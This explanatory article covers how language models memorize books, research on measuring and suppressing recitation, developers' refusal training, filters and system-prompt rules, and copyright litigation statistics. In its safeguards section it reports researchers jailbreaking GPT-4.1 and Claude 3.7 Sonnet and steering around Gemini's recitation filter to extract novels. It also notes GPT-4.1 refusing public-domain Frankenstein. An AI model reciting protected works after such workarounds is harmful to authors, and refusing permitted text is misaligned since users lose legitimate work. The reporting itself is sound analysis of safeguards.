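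*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro, 2026) compared the probabilities of the two top-ranked tokens in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. The first was typically about 2,200 times as probable as the second on passages the model had memorized, but only about 7.5 times as probable on other passages.

A model's weights could contain a book's text even though nobody can read them. Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that a PDF is also a long string of numbers that nobody can read without a computer. They also give the example of the papyrus scrolls that Vesuvius buried in 79 CE, which were too fragile to unroll for more than two centuries after their discovery. The text was in the scrolls all that time, and scholars have recently begun to read it with scans and machine learning.

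Carlini, who led several of the early extraction studies, warns lawyers not to read too much into them. The studies show that models sometimes output their training data. That rules out a company's argument that its model is unable to do so, but it doesn't let an author assume that a model will output a whole book. In March 2025 Carlini thought that an author who claimed this would probably be wrong in any given case, though it was "not technically impossible". Ten months later, Ahmed and colleagues reported four books that could be extracted almost in full.

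Carlini's papers are a poor guide to how much models memorize, because they looked for private information instead of literature, used prompts meant to produce the worst case, and reported lower bounds. In a study of the image generator Stable Diffusion, researchers generated 500 images for each of 350,000 training examples and found copies of 109 of those examples. One court filing compared the 109 with all 175 million generated images, when the right comparison is with the 350,000 examples. The result is not a rate for artworks in general either, since the researchers were not looking for artworks.

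### A compressed file, a database and a poem learned by heart

Memorization is like compression in that a computer can rebuild the original from a file that looks nothing like it. But memorization is much less even. A ZIP file returns everything that went into it, and a JPEG discards the same kinds of detail from every photograph by fixed rules. In the 200-book study, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized practically all of *1984* but very little of most other books, and Sag notes that nobody can predict exactly which works a model will retain. A JPEG that has lost detail also looks blurred, whereas a model that has not memorized a passage writes a different one in equally fluent prose.

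The comparison can also mislead people who build these systems. The Atlantic reports that Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, said in 2022 that Stable Diffusion had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file "that can re-create any of those". The developers told the Copyright Office that the model had trained on two billion images with captions. Two gigabytes would leave about one byte for each image, and a byte has only 256 possible values, so the model can't contain all its training images, though it can reproduce some of them.

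Reisner's database comparison is right about where a model's predictions come from. Google has written that language models store "patterns in human language", and Reisner replies that those patterns come from particular books and articles. But a database returns only what someone has put into it, while a language model computes probabilities for any text, including sentences nobody has written before. Llama 3.1 70B trained on more than 200 tokens for each of its weights, so it can't have a separate entry for every context. An administrator can also delete one record from a database without affecting the others, but the weights that help reproduce a novel also help produce other text.

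Models behave more like a person who knows a poem by heart. Repetition fixes the words in memory, and the opening lines bring back the rest. A person who makes a mistake partway through may not be able to return to the correct text, and the same thing happened to models in many of the January runs.

AI companies compare models to human readers to argue that training is harmless. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has defended AI's "right to learn" from books "like a human can". But a person who memorizes a poem has also stored it, so the comparison gives no reason to think that a model stores nothing. The comparison also fails on scale, because hardly anyone can recite a novel and nobody can copy a reader's memory and rent it to millions of customers.

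### How much text fits in the weights

A bit is the standard unit of information, and it holds the answer to one yes-or-no question. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated in *How much do language models memorize?* that models built like OpenAI's GPT series can store about 3.6 bits per weight.

Their method relies on a link between prediction and compression. If a model gives a text the probability p, a standard technique can encode that text in about −log₂ p bits for anyone who has the model. Better predictions give shorter codes. Llama 1 30B, for instance, has about a 35% chance of producing one quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, so the quotation needs only 1.5 bits. By the same formula, the best-predicted 50-token passage from Emily Henry's novel, which Llama 3.1 70B had never seen, needs about 53. The amount that a model has memorized is the saving:

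bits memorized = bits needed without the model − bits needed with the model

When a model compresses ordinary prose, some of the bits it saves come from its general knowledge of English. Morris and colleagues removed that part by training models on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits of information, so a sequence carries 704 bits. Because the tokens are random, no general skill helps a model predict them.

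They trained small models from scratch on increasingly large collections of these sequences. The models memorized the small collections completely. Beyond a certain collection size, the total bits memorized stopped rising, and the team took that plateau as the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million weights levelled off at about 25 million bits, equivalent to nearly 36,000 sequences.

At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights could store about 252 billion bits, or 31.5 gigabytes. If it trained on 15 trillion tokens, as Llama 3.1 70B roughly did, it could store only about 0.017 bits per token. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) found that the open-weight model OLMo 2 7B is about as uncertain of each token as if it were choosing among 19 equally likely ones, which is equivalent to about 4.25 bits per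 token. At that rate, the 70-billion-weight model would have room for about 0.4% of its training text.

But 0.4% of 15 trillion tokens is still a lot of text. A 100,000-word novel is about 133,000 tokens, or about 570,000 bits, so the weights could hold more than 400,000 such novels if they held nothing else. That is over twice the number of books in Books3, so lack of space doesn't explain why Llama 3.1 70B memorized so little of most of those books. *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* would fill the capacity of only about 125,000 weights, fewer than two in every million.

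These figures are rough. Morris and colleagues measured capacity in models with 100,000 to 20 million weights, so applying their result to a model with 70 billion means extrapolating by a factor of at least 3,500. Their figure is also a lower bound, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the data. But they trained each model for a million steps on data that could only be memorized. A commercial model also needs its weights for grammar, facts and reasoning, so it may store less text per weight.

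Other experiments have given lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per weight, based on artificial facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits, from a version of the experiment that used random labels. A model with 70 billion weights could hold almost 100,000 novels at 0.8 bits per weight, but only a tiny fraction of its training data even at 4 bits.

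Morris and colleagues then repeated their experiment on web text with all duplicates removed. With small datasets, the models memorized individual passages. Once the dataset exceeded a model's capacity, the model began to improve at predicting text it had never seen. The researchers suggest that a model without room for every example has to share information between examples, and that this sharing produces general knowledge.

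When the dataset was large enough, the models completed passages from their training data no more often than unseen passages. This is compatible with the January study, because each passage appeared only once in this dataset, whereas production models have probably trained on many copies of *Harry Potter*.

### What happens when researchers suppress recitation

If a model only stored and retrieved text, it could do little once its ability to recite was suppressed. Merullo and colleagues at the AI company Goodfire tried suppressing that ability in OLMo 2 7B.

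The researchers studied how the model's predictions change when its weights shift slightly in a given direction, meaning many weights change at once in fixed proportions. Some shifts badly damage the model's recall of one memorized passage, but each passage is sensitive to different directions. These effects mostly cancel out when averaged over about 20 million tokens of text, while directions that matter for many texts still have a strong average effect. In three of the model's 32 layers, they kept the directions with the strongest average effect and removed the rest.

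They tested the edited model on passages that the original model had almost always reproduced. The edited model reproduced only 3.4% of the passages from its training data and 16.1% of a separate set of historical quotations. A rival method, which trains on examples of the text to suppress, reduced the rate to 6.0% for the training passages but only to 60.0% for the quotations.

The edited model kept most of its other abilities, though not equally. The table gives its accuracy as a share of the original model's.

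| Task | Accuracy kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions, with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions, without a source text | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Exact recitation | 3–16% |

In one word problem about sheep, the edited model followed the same steps as the original, but added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Its accuracy fell most on rarer kinds of fact. It dropped by 78% on the names of companies' chief executives but hardly changed on the largest city in each country.

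Recitation and logical reasoning therefore seem to depend on partly different directions in the weights, with facts and arithmetic somewhere in between. Merullo and colleagues speculate that arithmetic suffers because the model memorized many sums, or because it calculates using precise mechanisms that it rarely needs for other text.

The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. The researchers don't claim to have erased the memorized passages, which might return after further training. The passages they tested were at most a few dozen tokens long, so the effect on a whole memorized novel is unknown.

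Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro suppressed recitation differently, by switching off attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier words when it predicts the next one. In GPT-2 XL, they found 729 heads out of 1,200 that the model could do without when predicting Wikipedia text. With those heads off, the model completed 473 memorized passages, down from 5,540, and predicted Wikipedia text slightly better. Switching off 729 heads at random reduced the number further, to 330, but also ruined the model's general predictions.

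They repeated this with two other models and a second test for choosing the heads, and recitation fell by 44% to 94%. The two tests identified different heads, but removing either set reduced recitation, which suggests that memorized text is spread widely through a model. The Goodfire experiment is stronger evidence that recitation is separate from reasoning, because these researchers did not test reasoning. All three models are also old and small by current standards.

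For *Memory Dial* (2026), researchers trained sets of models that differed only in how strongly the training encouraged memorization. Models trained with a stronger push to memorize did memorize more, but their results on unseen examples stayed about the same.

Some memorization is useful, however. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of English verbs. A general rule turns "jump" into "jumped", but a model has to memorize that "go" becomes "went". The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports that memorization has its strongest effect when models answer factual questions, while their output tends to be more original in translation and reasoning.

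### Which claims the extraction results refute

Google's statement that a model contains no copy of its training data is wrong as a general description of the technology. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a later Google model, output long near-exact passages from a novel. The statement could still be legally correct if courts decide that weights don't count as a copy.

OpenAI accurately describes the weights as numbers that reflect statistical relationships, but a book's text could still be stored in them. If those relationships are specific enough to produce the words of *1984* in order, then for anyone trying to extract the novel, the model has effectively stored it.

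The companies' weaker claim, that memorization is rare, holds up better for the average book. But that doesn't help the author of a very popular book, which a model may have memorized almost whole.

Reisner is right that models store some books, but the evidence does not support his claim that they do this instead of learning. A model has room for only a small part of its training text, and OLMo 2 7B could still reason after it had lost most of its ability to recite. In the January runs, GPT-4.1 also wrote new sentences about the characters of *A Game of Thrones*, which it could not have retrieved from the novel.

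Extraction experiments measure how much of a model's output matches a book. They don't show whether the model understands the book or whether its learning resembles a person's.

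## What safeguards had the developers built, and how well did they work?

A developer can keep a book out of the training data so that the model doesn't memorize it. To try to stop a model from reproducing a book it has memorized, the developer can train it to refuse or use separate software to check users' requests and the model's answers. The January study tested these protections as a customer would encounter them, so it shows what got through but not always which protection failed.

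### What each layer can catch

| Measure | What it can prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and cleaning the training data | Memorization itself | Quotations and copies that the developer doesn't find |
| Training the model to refuse | Recitation in reply to a plain request | Requests unlike those in the training examples |
| Filtering requests | Open requests for a protected text | Requests that look harmless on their own |
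| Filtering answers | Copied text, whatever the request was | Altered text, and text missing from the reference collection |

Only the first measure limits what a model memorizes. The other three try to keep memorized text out of its output, and they are easier to lose. Someone who downloads an open-weight model doesn't get the filters, and Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning could undo the protections of production models too.

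Developers train a model to refuse by using example conversations in which, for instance, a user asks for the lyrics of a copyrighted song and the reply politely declines. The training software adjusts the model's weights to make such replies more likely. This mainly changes how the model responds to a request, and the song can remain in the weights.

A refusal is therefore likely but not certain, so someone who keeps trying may succeed. Suppose a model complies with 0.1% of attempts and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is then about 1% for ten attempts and 99.3% for 5,000. To keep the risk at 1% over the study's limit of 10,000 attempts, the model could comply with only about one attempt in a million. The developer could get the same 1% risk without changing the model by stopping the customer after ten attempts, which is probably much easier than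 making the model comply a thousand times less often.

The model can't spot a pattern of requests across conversations by itself, because it handles each one without knowing about the others, but software that monitors the whole account can. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, mentions "monitoring for unusual activity" and blocking specific requests as precautions the company may take outside the model.

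A filter on requests can block someone who asks for chapter one of a named novel. It is less effective when the request is only to continue a story, since a novelist drafting with a chatbot might send the same words. A filter on answers has more information because it checks the text itself, but it needs a collection of protected texts to compare with and a limit on how similar an answer can be to them.

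### The written rules

The Model Spec requires OpenAI's models to respect creators and "their intellectual property rights" while still trying to help the user. OpenAI gives this rule the highest of five levels of authority, so neither users nor the businesses that build on its models can switch it off. In one of the rule's two examples, a user asks for the lyrics of a copyrighted song, and the model should decline and offer to discuss the song's themes. The other example is about getting around a news site's paywall. Neither example involves a novel, and the rule sets no limit on how much a model may quote.

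OpenAI makes an exception for text that users supply themselves. The model may translate, summarize or reformat it, and should assume that the user has the right to provide it. But it should not fill in missing parts of material it would otherwise have to withhold. Someone who pastes in the first sentence of a protected novel and asks for the rest is asking the model to fill in missing parts, so the exception wouldn't cover the requests in the January study.

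This version of the Model Spec dates from 27 October 2025, shortly after the experiments ended, but the rule is older. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi quoted the same sentence from the first version, which OpenAI published in May 2024, eleven months before the version of GPT-4.1 that the researchers tested. OpenAI had therefore already ruled out such output when that model recited thousands of words from *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. In March 2026, in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, the company called the spec its "formal framework for model behavior". The spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and the company concedes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

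Anthropic's most explicit published rule is newer and appears in the system prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, a model from September 2026. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer puts before every conversation, so it can change how a model behaves without changing its weights. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared the Fable 5.1 prompt with the one for the previous version, Fable 5, and found a long new section on copyright.

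The new section forbids Claude to reproduce any part of a song lyric, poem, book or article. That is stricter than copyright law, which allows some quotation. Once Claude has declined a request, it must also decline narrower or reworded versions for the rest of the conversation. Lyrics and poems first published before 1929 are exempt, but Claude must rely on its own knowledge of the date, not the user's word, and decline if it is unsure. US copyright has expired on works published before 1931, so the rule leaves a margin of two years. Read literally, the exemption doesn't cover novels, so Claude would have to refuse to reproduce a paragraph of *Frankenstein*, which Anthropic may not have intended.

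Willison doubts that the timing is a coincidence. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell had sued Anthropic over song lyrics days before. In an earlier dispute with music publishers, Anthropic had also agreed to stop Claude from giving out copyrighted lyrics, according to a Gizmodo headline.

It is doubtful that the rule would have changed the January results much. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) covers the claude.ai website and the company's phone apps, while the researchers used the API, where customers write their own instructions. The rule also works only if the model follows it. Willison tested one example from a neighbouring rule, which bans drawings of known characters, and Claude declined to draw Sonic the Hedgehog. But the prompt includes that same request with a sample answer, so the test is weak evidence of how Claude would handle requests that Anthropic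 did not anticipate. Outsiders also don't have the full instructions. When Willison asked Claude about a tool that the published prompt doesn't mention, it described further rules that Anthropic adds for particular features.

### How the protections held up

Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused the opening request, and both complied after being jailbroken. In early trials Claude also refused some later requests, but it stopped doing so after the researchers adjusted their setup. GPT-4.1 resisted the jailbreak longest and refused again in every main run.

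GPT-4.1's refusals limited copying more than any other safeguard in the study, but they were poorly targeted. The model also ended its run on *Frankenstein* with a refusal, although the novel is in the public domain.

Developers often describe their protections as layers, each catching what the last one missed. If refusals miss one request in 100, a filter misses one answer in 100, and the two fail independently, copied text should get through once in 10,000 times. That figure also assumes that the outcome of one request doesn't affect the next. In the study it plainly did, because after one success at the start, Ahmed and colleagues could often send hundreds of requests in a run without encountering a filter.

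Google's filter interrupted some runs. In early trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped returning text after a number of requests and gave only a link to Google's documentation, which indicated that the researchers had run into a block on reciting copyrighted material. They found a way to trigger the block less often, and the model went on to output most of the first *Harry Potter* book.

### What Google's filter blocks

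Google describes this filter briefly and not quite consistently. According to its *Troubleshooting guide*, a model that stops because of "recitation" has produced output that "may resemble certain data". Google Cloud's software reference defines the same stop as a response "flagged for unauthorized citations". In *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API*, a website owner, Halas, quoted a blunter definition from Google's documentation, that the content "potentially contains copyright violations". None of these definitions specifies how long a match must be to trigger the block, or which texts Google checks against.

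Halas complained that Google's software had blocked Gemini's translation of pages from a website that Halas owned. The software listed only links to that website as its sources, so the filter apparently compares answers at least partly with web pages. It might therefore protect websites better than novels, though nobody outside Google can check this.

The case also shows that a stricter filter would block more legitimate work. Halas asked how to register as the owner of the text and was told on Google's forum that "there is no way to bypass the behavior". Another developer, who runs a legal assistant on a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash, reported a similar problem in a forum post titled *finishReason*. Users upload their own contracts, leases and police reports for the assistant to summarize, but the filter kept cutting off its answers partway through. The developer said this was becoming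 more common.

In both cases the text came from the user's request, not from the model's weights. A filter that only compares the answer with a collection of documents can't distinguish text the model memorized in training from text it copied from a user's file. OpenAI's exception for text that users supply addresses this problem, but it is a rule for the model, which receives the whole conversation, rather than for a filter. Google could in principle have its filter ignore any match that also appears in the user's request. The filter would then let the model repeat a pirated novel that a customer had pasted in, but the customer would already have the text.

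### Why exact matching isn't enough

The simplest filter on answers looks for long runs of words identical to a protected text. Suppose it blocks any exact run of 50 words, and a model recites a novel but gets every 40th word wrong. No exact run is longer than 39 words, so the filter blocks nothing, and the reader gets 97.5% of the novel's words in the right places. The January study's measure would count all of those words, because it bridges one-word gaps.

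For the 2022 paper *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito and colleagues built a filter that perfectly prevented a model from repeating its training text word for word. The model still leaked memorized text in slightly altered form, in some cases even when the prompts had not been changed to get around the filter. When the filter blocks the author's exact next word, a model that has memorized the passage can pick a close substitute and then continue the passage.

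Lowering the limit from 50 words would catch more of these near-copies, but it would also block more legitimate text. The Wikipedia experiment showed that a model sometimes matches ten tokens of text it has never seen because the prose is predictable. A filter that strict would interrupt much ordinary writing and make the service nearly unusable for lawyers quoting standard clauses.

A better filter would tolerate small gaps, much as near-verbatim recall does. This takes more computing because the software has to search for approximate matches while the customer waits. It is still feasible for a short list of books, which might be enough because the open-weight models had heavily memorized few books.

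### Taking a book out of a trained model

Developers could avoid all this if they could delete a book from a model's weights. The only sure way is to retrain the model from scratch without the book. That is enormously expensive for a large commercial model, and the developer would have to repeat it whenever another author complained. Cheaper methods, called *machine unlearning*, adjust the finished model instead.

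Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that people expect machine unlearning both to remove information from a model's weights and to suppress it in the output. Achieving one doesn't guarantee the other. A model that has stopped reciting a novel may still have it in its weights. Similarly, a model that never trained on a Spider-Man comic may still describe the hero in detail because its training data included reviews and fan pages. Cooper and colleagues conclude that unlearning is not a general-purpose solution.

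Popular novels are especially hard to remove from training data. Deleting one pirated file of *Harry Potter* would leave the other copies and the quotations, and quotations alone seem to have been enough for Phi 4 to memorize parts of the book.

Suppression has the opposite weakness. It may cover little beyond the examples the developer thought of. In the Goodfire experiment, training a model on examples of text to suppress worked far less well on a separate set of quotations. Goodfire's own edit carried over better, but it targeted recitation in general, so it doesn't show that anyone can delete one chosen book.

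It is also hard to confirm that unlearning has worked. Failing to extract a book is weak evidence that the model has forgotten it, as the January study's restarted GPT-4.1 runs showed. A developer can calculate how likely the model still is to produce each passage, but later training could raise a low probability again.

### How the companies responded

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the researchers' notice of 9 September 2025. Ahmed and colleagues don't mention an acknowledgement from xAI or report that any of the four companies told them of a fix.

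Anthropic had withdrawn Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat application by 29 November. The researchers don't claim that their findings led to this, and it is at least as likely to have been a routine retirement, since the model was nine months old and companies regularly retire older models. The procedure still worked on some of the systems on 9 December, so at least one company had not blocked it three months after the researchers reported it. They don't name those systems, which may have been prudent, but readers can't tell which companies had improved their safeguards.

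According to heise, OpenAI argued earlier, in its dispute with the New York Times, that the newspaper had used misleading prompts, that no real user would use the models that way, and that verbatim output was a rare bug. heise thinks the January study contradicts this position, but it does so only in part. Google's and xAI's models needed no jailbreak, so their developers could not easily blame misleading prompts, but OpenAI's own model did need one. The study also did not measure how often models copy text in normal use, so it can't refute OpenAI's claim that verbatim output is rare.

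### Are reasonable efforts enough?

Ahmed and colleagues accept that perfect safeguards may be impossible. They suggest that preventing copied output may instead depend on "reasonable best efforts", a phrase from the unlearning paper, of which Cooper was also the lead author. There is a good case for this standard because each layer fails some of the time, stricter filters block legitimate work, and few people would pay over $100 and send hundreds of requests to extract a book they could buy in paperback. The researchers also quote the 200-book study's remark that "there are easier and more effective ways to pirate a book."

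The word "reasonable" is a problem because Ahmed and colleagues don't say which of the four companies met that standard. It is hard to see how Grok 3 could have, since it continued copyrighted novels at the first request and refused only once in all its runs. The standard would have to be very low to cover both Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also complied at the first request, although Google did have a filter that sometimes worked.

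One could argue that only the training data matters, and that developers should use nothing but licensed or carefully deduplicated text. The advantage is that a model can't recite what it never memorized, no matter who prompts it or how, even after someone fine-tunes or downloads it.

A licence gives a developer permission to train on a novel, but the model may memorize it just as thoroughly as it would without one. The publisher presumably doesn't want the chatbot to give the book away, so the developer would still need refusals and filters. Deduplication reduces memorization but doesn't end it, especially for famous novels, whose copies are hard to find in the training data. Clean data would make the other safeguards less important, but developers would still need them.

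It might be more useful to judge reasonable effort by whether a developer has checked what its model memorized. When companies report on memorization at all, they generally use the standard 50-token test, as Google did for Gemini 1.5 and Meta for Llama 3. The average result can be low even when a model has heavily memorized one bestseller, and the test detects little memorization in a finished chatbot.

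Developers could test for memorized books much better than outsiders can, because they have both the weights and the training data. Before releasing a model, they could calculate the probability it assigns to each passage in the few thousand most-quoted books. They would then know which titles to remove or deduplicate in the next training run, and which to put in the answer filter until then. A 100,000-word novel divides into about 1,300 passages of 100 tokens, and the model would have to process each only once.

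## How often does copied text appear in ordinary use?

The January study measured what a determined researcher can get out of a model, not how often chatbots reproduce passages from novels in response to ordinary requests, such as for a recipe or a cover letter. Measuring that requires searching real conversations, which AI companies normally keep private. OpenAI and Microsoft have had to hand over millions of them in a group of copyright lawsuits in New York.

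The plaintiffs include the New York Times, other news publishers, and authors such as John Grisham and George R.R. Martin. On 4 September 2026, both companies asked the judge to rule in their favour without a trial, and their briefs gave counts from the conversations.

### What the experts found in the logs

An expert hired by OpenAI searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 instances of verbatim copying, according to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). That is 0.00012%, or about one conversation in 830,000. The brief doesn't state how long a match had to be to count. Experts hired by the publishers found similar or lower rates, from 0.00011% for the Times and the Daily News group down to 0.000002% for The Intercept. The longest verbatim passages the brief lists are 29 and 43 words.

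In the authors' case, OpenAI (2026) reported searching the same 20 million conversations for passages from 212 books. This time its expert also counted near-verbatim passages, and found 14. Twelve were 32 words or shorter, and the other two were 67 and 122 words. The brief adds that no passage exceeded 0.017% of a book, but a book would have to be about 720,000 words long for 122 words to be that small a share, so one of the two numbers is probably wrong. The authors' side searched a larger, overlapping sample of 108 million conversations and found 31 instances.

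According to Microsoft (2026), the authors' own expert, Shawn Shan, searched 8.2 million conversations with its chatbot, Copilot, for text from 212 books and found 24 responses with 30 matching words. He found no matches for 202 of the books.

The count for news is far higher. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims*, reports that an expert hired by the publishers found 59,545 Copilot logs that shared at least 16 words with the publishers' news content. Abu-Fadel doesn't say whether the 16 words had to be consecutive.

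| Conversations | Works | Who hired the expert | Shortest match counted | Matches | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million, ChatGPT | News articles | OpenAI | Not stated | 24 | 0.00012% |
| 20 million, ChatGPT | 212 books | OpenAI | Not stated | 14 | 0.00007% |
| 108 million, ChatGPT | 212 books | The authors | Not stated | 31 | 0.00003% |
| 8.2 million, Copilot | 212 books | The authors | 30 words | 24 | 0.00029% |
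| 8.2 million, Copilot | News content | The publishers | 16 words | 59,545 | 0.73% |

The companies chose which results to put in their briefs, but opposing experts got similarly tiny rates for ChatGPT. That is good evidence that the conversations they searched contain very little long copied text from these works. The small differences between the rates are less informative, because a count of 24 is compatible with a true average of about 15 to 36 per 20 million conversations.

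The experts searched only for works named in the lawsuits. If ChatGPT had reproduced a novel by an author who hadn't sued, they would not have counted it.

A low rate also doesn't mean that the models memorized little, because the logs record what users received after the safeguards had acted. OpenAI describes a filter that checks each answer, as the model generates it, against a list of training passages that the company's tests found likely to be regurgitated. If OpenAI gave special attention to the plaintiffs' works when it made that list, the rate could be higher for other authors.

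OpenAI's expert reviewed 68 alleged cases of copying from both sides' reports and judged that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of them. In the other five, someone could have reused the text without knowing where it came from.

### Why one count can give several rates

The rate for OpenAI's 14 book passages depends heavily on whether it is calculated per conversation or per answer. The 20 million conversations contained 95 million answers, because users often ask follow-up questions.

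- Divided by conversations, the rate is 14 / 20,000,000, or 0.00007%. That is one in 1.4 million.
- Divided by answers, it is 14 / 95,000,000, or 0.000015%. That is one in 6.8 million.

Both figures are rates for all conversations, including unrelated ones such as requests for help with a spreadsheet. An author might care more about the rate among conversations in which someone asked for text from one of the books. The brief doesn't include the number of such conversations, but if there were 2,000, the rate among them would be 0.7%, or 10,000 times the rate for all conversations.

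Even a very low rate can produce many copied passages across billions of conversations. The New York Times says OpenAI has compressed tens of billions of ChatGPT conversations for storage. If the sample is representative, a rate of 0.00007% would mean about 7,000 such passages in every ten billion conversations.

These rates also don't measure the length of each passage. A search that counts instances treats a 30-word quotation the same as a whole chapter. If one user in the sample had extracted an entire novel in a single conversation, that conversation could have added only one to the count.

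The minimum length of a match matters at least as much as the denominator. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024), Michael Aerni and colleagues gave popular chatbots harmless tasks, such as writing a letter or a tutorial, and looked for stretches of at least 50 characters that also appeared word for word on the internet. For some kinds of task, such stretches made up as much as 15% of the chatbots' text, and in the worst cases an entire answer was already online.

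Fifty characters is about nine words, so much of this overlap was probably stock phrasing. But texts that people wrote for the same tasks overlapped with the internet far less, so ordinary English can't account for all of it. The finding is compatible with the log counts because Aerni and colleagues looked for matches with any web page, while the lawyers' experts looked for particular works.

### Memorized text and fetched text

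A chatbot can also copy text it never memorized. OpenAI added a web search tool to ChatGPT in early 2023. When a question needs current information, the software turns it into a search query, receives short excerpts from a search engine and may then request some of the pages. The model writes its answer with passages from those pages in its context, and it can repeat sentences from them just as it can repeat text the user has pasted in.

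Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining regurgitation* that the two kinds of copying can look identical to the user. Rijo's example is CNN's May 2026 lawsuit against the AI search company Perplexity. CNN alleges that Perplexity's browser assistant reproduced text from a paywalled article while the subscription prompt was still on the screen.

If an article came out after the model's training data ends, the model can't have memorized it. For older texts, an investigator needs a record of what the software fetched to tell whether the model reproduced the text from memory.

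The causes also need different remedies. A search tool can still fetch an article that has been removed from the training data, and any copy in a model's weights remains there even if the search tool is blocked.

This distinction explains much of the gap between Microsoft's two counts. The 59,545 matches are with news content that the software fetched and gave to the model to "ground" Copilot's answers, so they are poor evidence of memorization. A sixteen-word match is also short enough to come from a single quoted sentence.

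How the 8.2 million conversations were chosen also affects the two counts differently. Microsoft says they all mentioned the publishers' websites, which made copied news more likely to turn up. There is no obvious reason why discussing a news site would make a page of a Grisham novel more likely to appear, so the sample is a weaker test for books. Some of the 24 book matches could also be quotations that Copilot fetched from the web.

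OpenAI relies on the same distinction. In a brief of 23 October 2026, it argued that the publishers confuse training with web browsing and repeated its count of 24, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

### What deliberate tests produced

Both sides also tried to make OpenAI's models copy. OpenAI's expert first sent prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no copied text in more than 68,000 answers. For 19 articles, the expert then used adversarial prompts, which are designed to force copying. After more than 9,400 attempts, ChatGPT had reproduced 2.3% of their content on average.

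Experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis worked on a much larger scale. By OpenAI's account, they used over 250 million prompts, models that are not public and settings that ordinary ChatGPT users can't change. They extracted some text from fewer than 2.6% of those publishers' works and, when they did, it made up less than 4.4% of the work on average.

A small percentage of such a large collection can still be many articles. The Times alone is suing over about six million articles, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. If the true share is close to 2.6%, the experts got text from more than 150,000 articles.

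The 4.4% covers only articles that yielded some text. Across all the works, assuming similar lengths, the publishers' experts extracted at most about 0.1% of the text (2.6% × 4.4%). OpenAI's expert extracted about 20 times as much per article, probably partly because that expert sent about 500 prompts per article, whereas 250 million prompts over more than six million articles would average at most about 40 each. The experts may also have counted matches differently.

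In the book tests, Shan sent the models about 5.3 million prompts, most of which contained passages from the books, often hundreds of words long. Fewer than 1% of the prompts, or up to about 53,000, produced a 30-word match. The longest match was 1,899 words from *A Game of Thrones*.

That is far more than Ahmed and colleagues extracted from GPT-4.1, which reproduced at most 226 words of the same novel. But they supplied only a short seed, and the lawsuits concern older OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini.

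These results are consistent with the 95.8% figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025 because the percentages measure different things. The 95.8% is the share of one extremely popular book that the model output. The 2.6% is the share of millions of articles from which other models reproduced any text. Two thirds of the Times articles date from before 1981, and most have probably been copied online far less often than a bestselling novel. The 0.00012% is a share of conversations, nearly all of which were unrelated to the articles.

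### Why the plaintiffs reject the sample

In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations. The New York Times' *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions* (2026) accuses OpenAI of deleting billions of conversations after the first lawsuit, some of them in breach of a court order.

The publishers had asked for 120 million conversations and accepted 20 million as a first step. They say that OpenAI then replaced about a tenth of the conversations in the sample. It had deleted over a million of them, and it replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The publishers' main complaint is that the final sample includes too few conversations in which ChatGPT searched the web, which would distort a count of fetched text more than a count of memorized text.

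OpenAI also redacted parts of the conversations, saying this protected users' privacy. The first version had 19 billion redactions, and the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, called it "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January 2026, but the publishers say it still conceals some of their names and web addresses. A redaction in the middle of a copied passage could prevent an exact match.

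The replacements alone probably didn't change the overall finding that copied articles are rare. If copied articles were ten times as common in two million missing conversations as in the rest of the sample, the total would rise from 24 to about 46, or 0.00023%. The conversations that OpenAI deleted before anyone drew the sample are a bigger problem, because nobody can now check what they contained. The Times doesn't show that copying was more common in them.

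In July 2025 the publishers' expert estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of the sample would contain relevant material, according to a letter to the court from OpenAI (2025). That would be 200 to 1,200 conversations, many more than 24, but "relevant" may cover more than verbatim copying.

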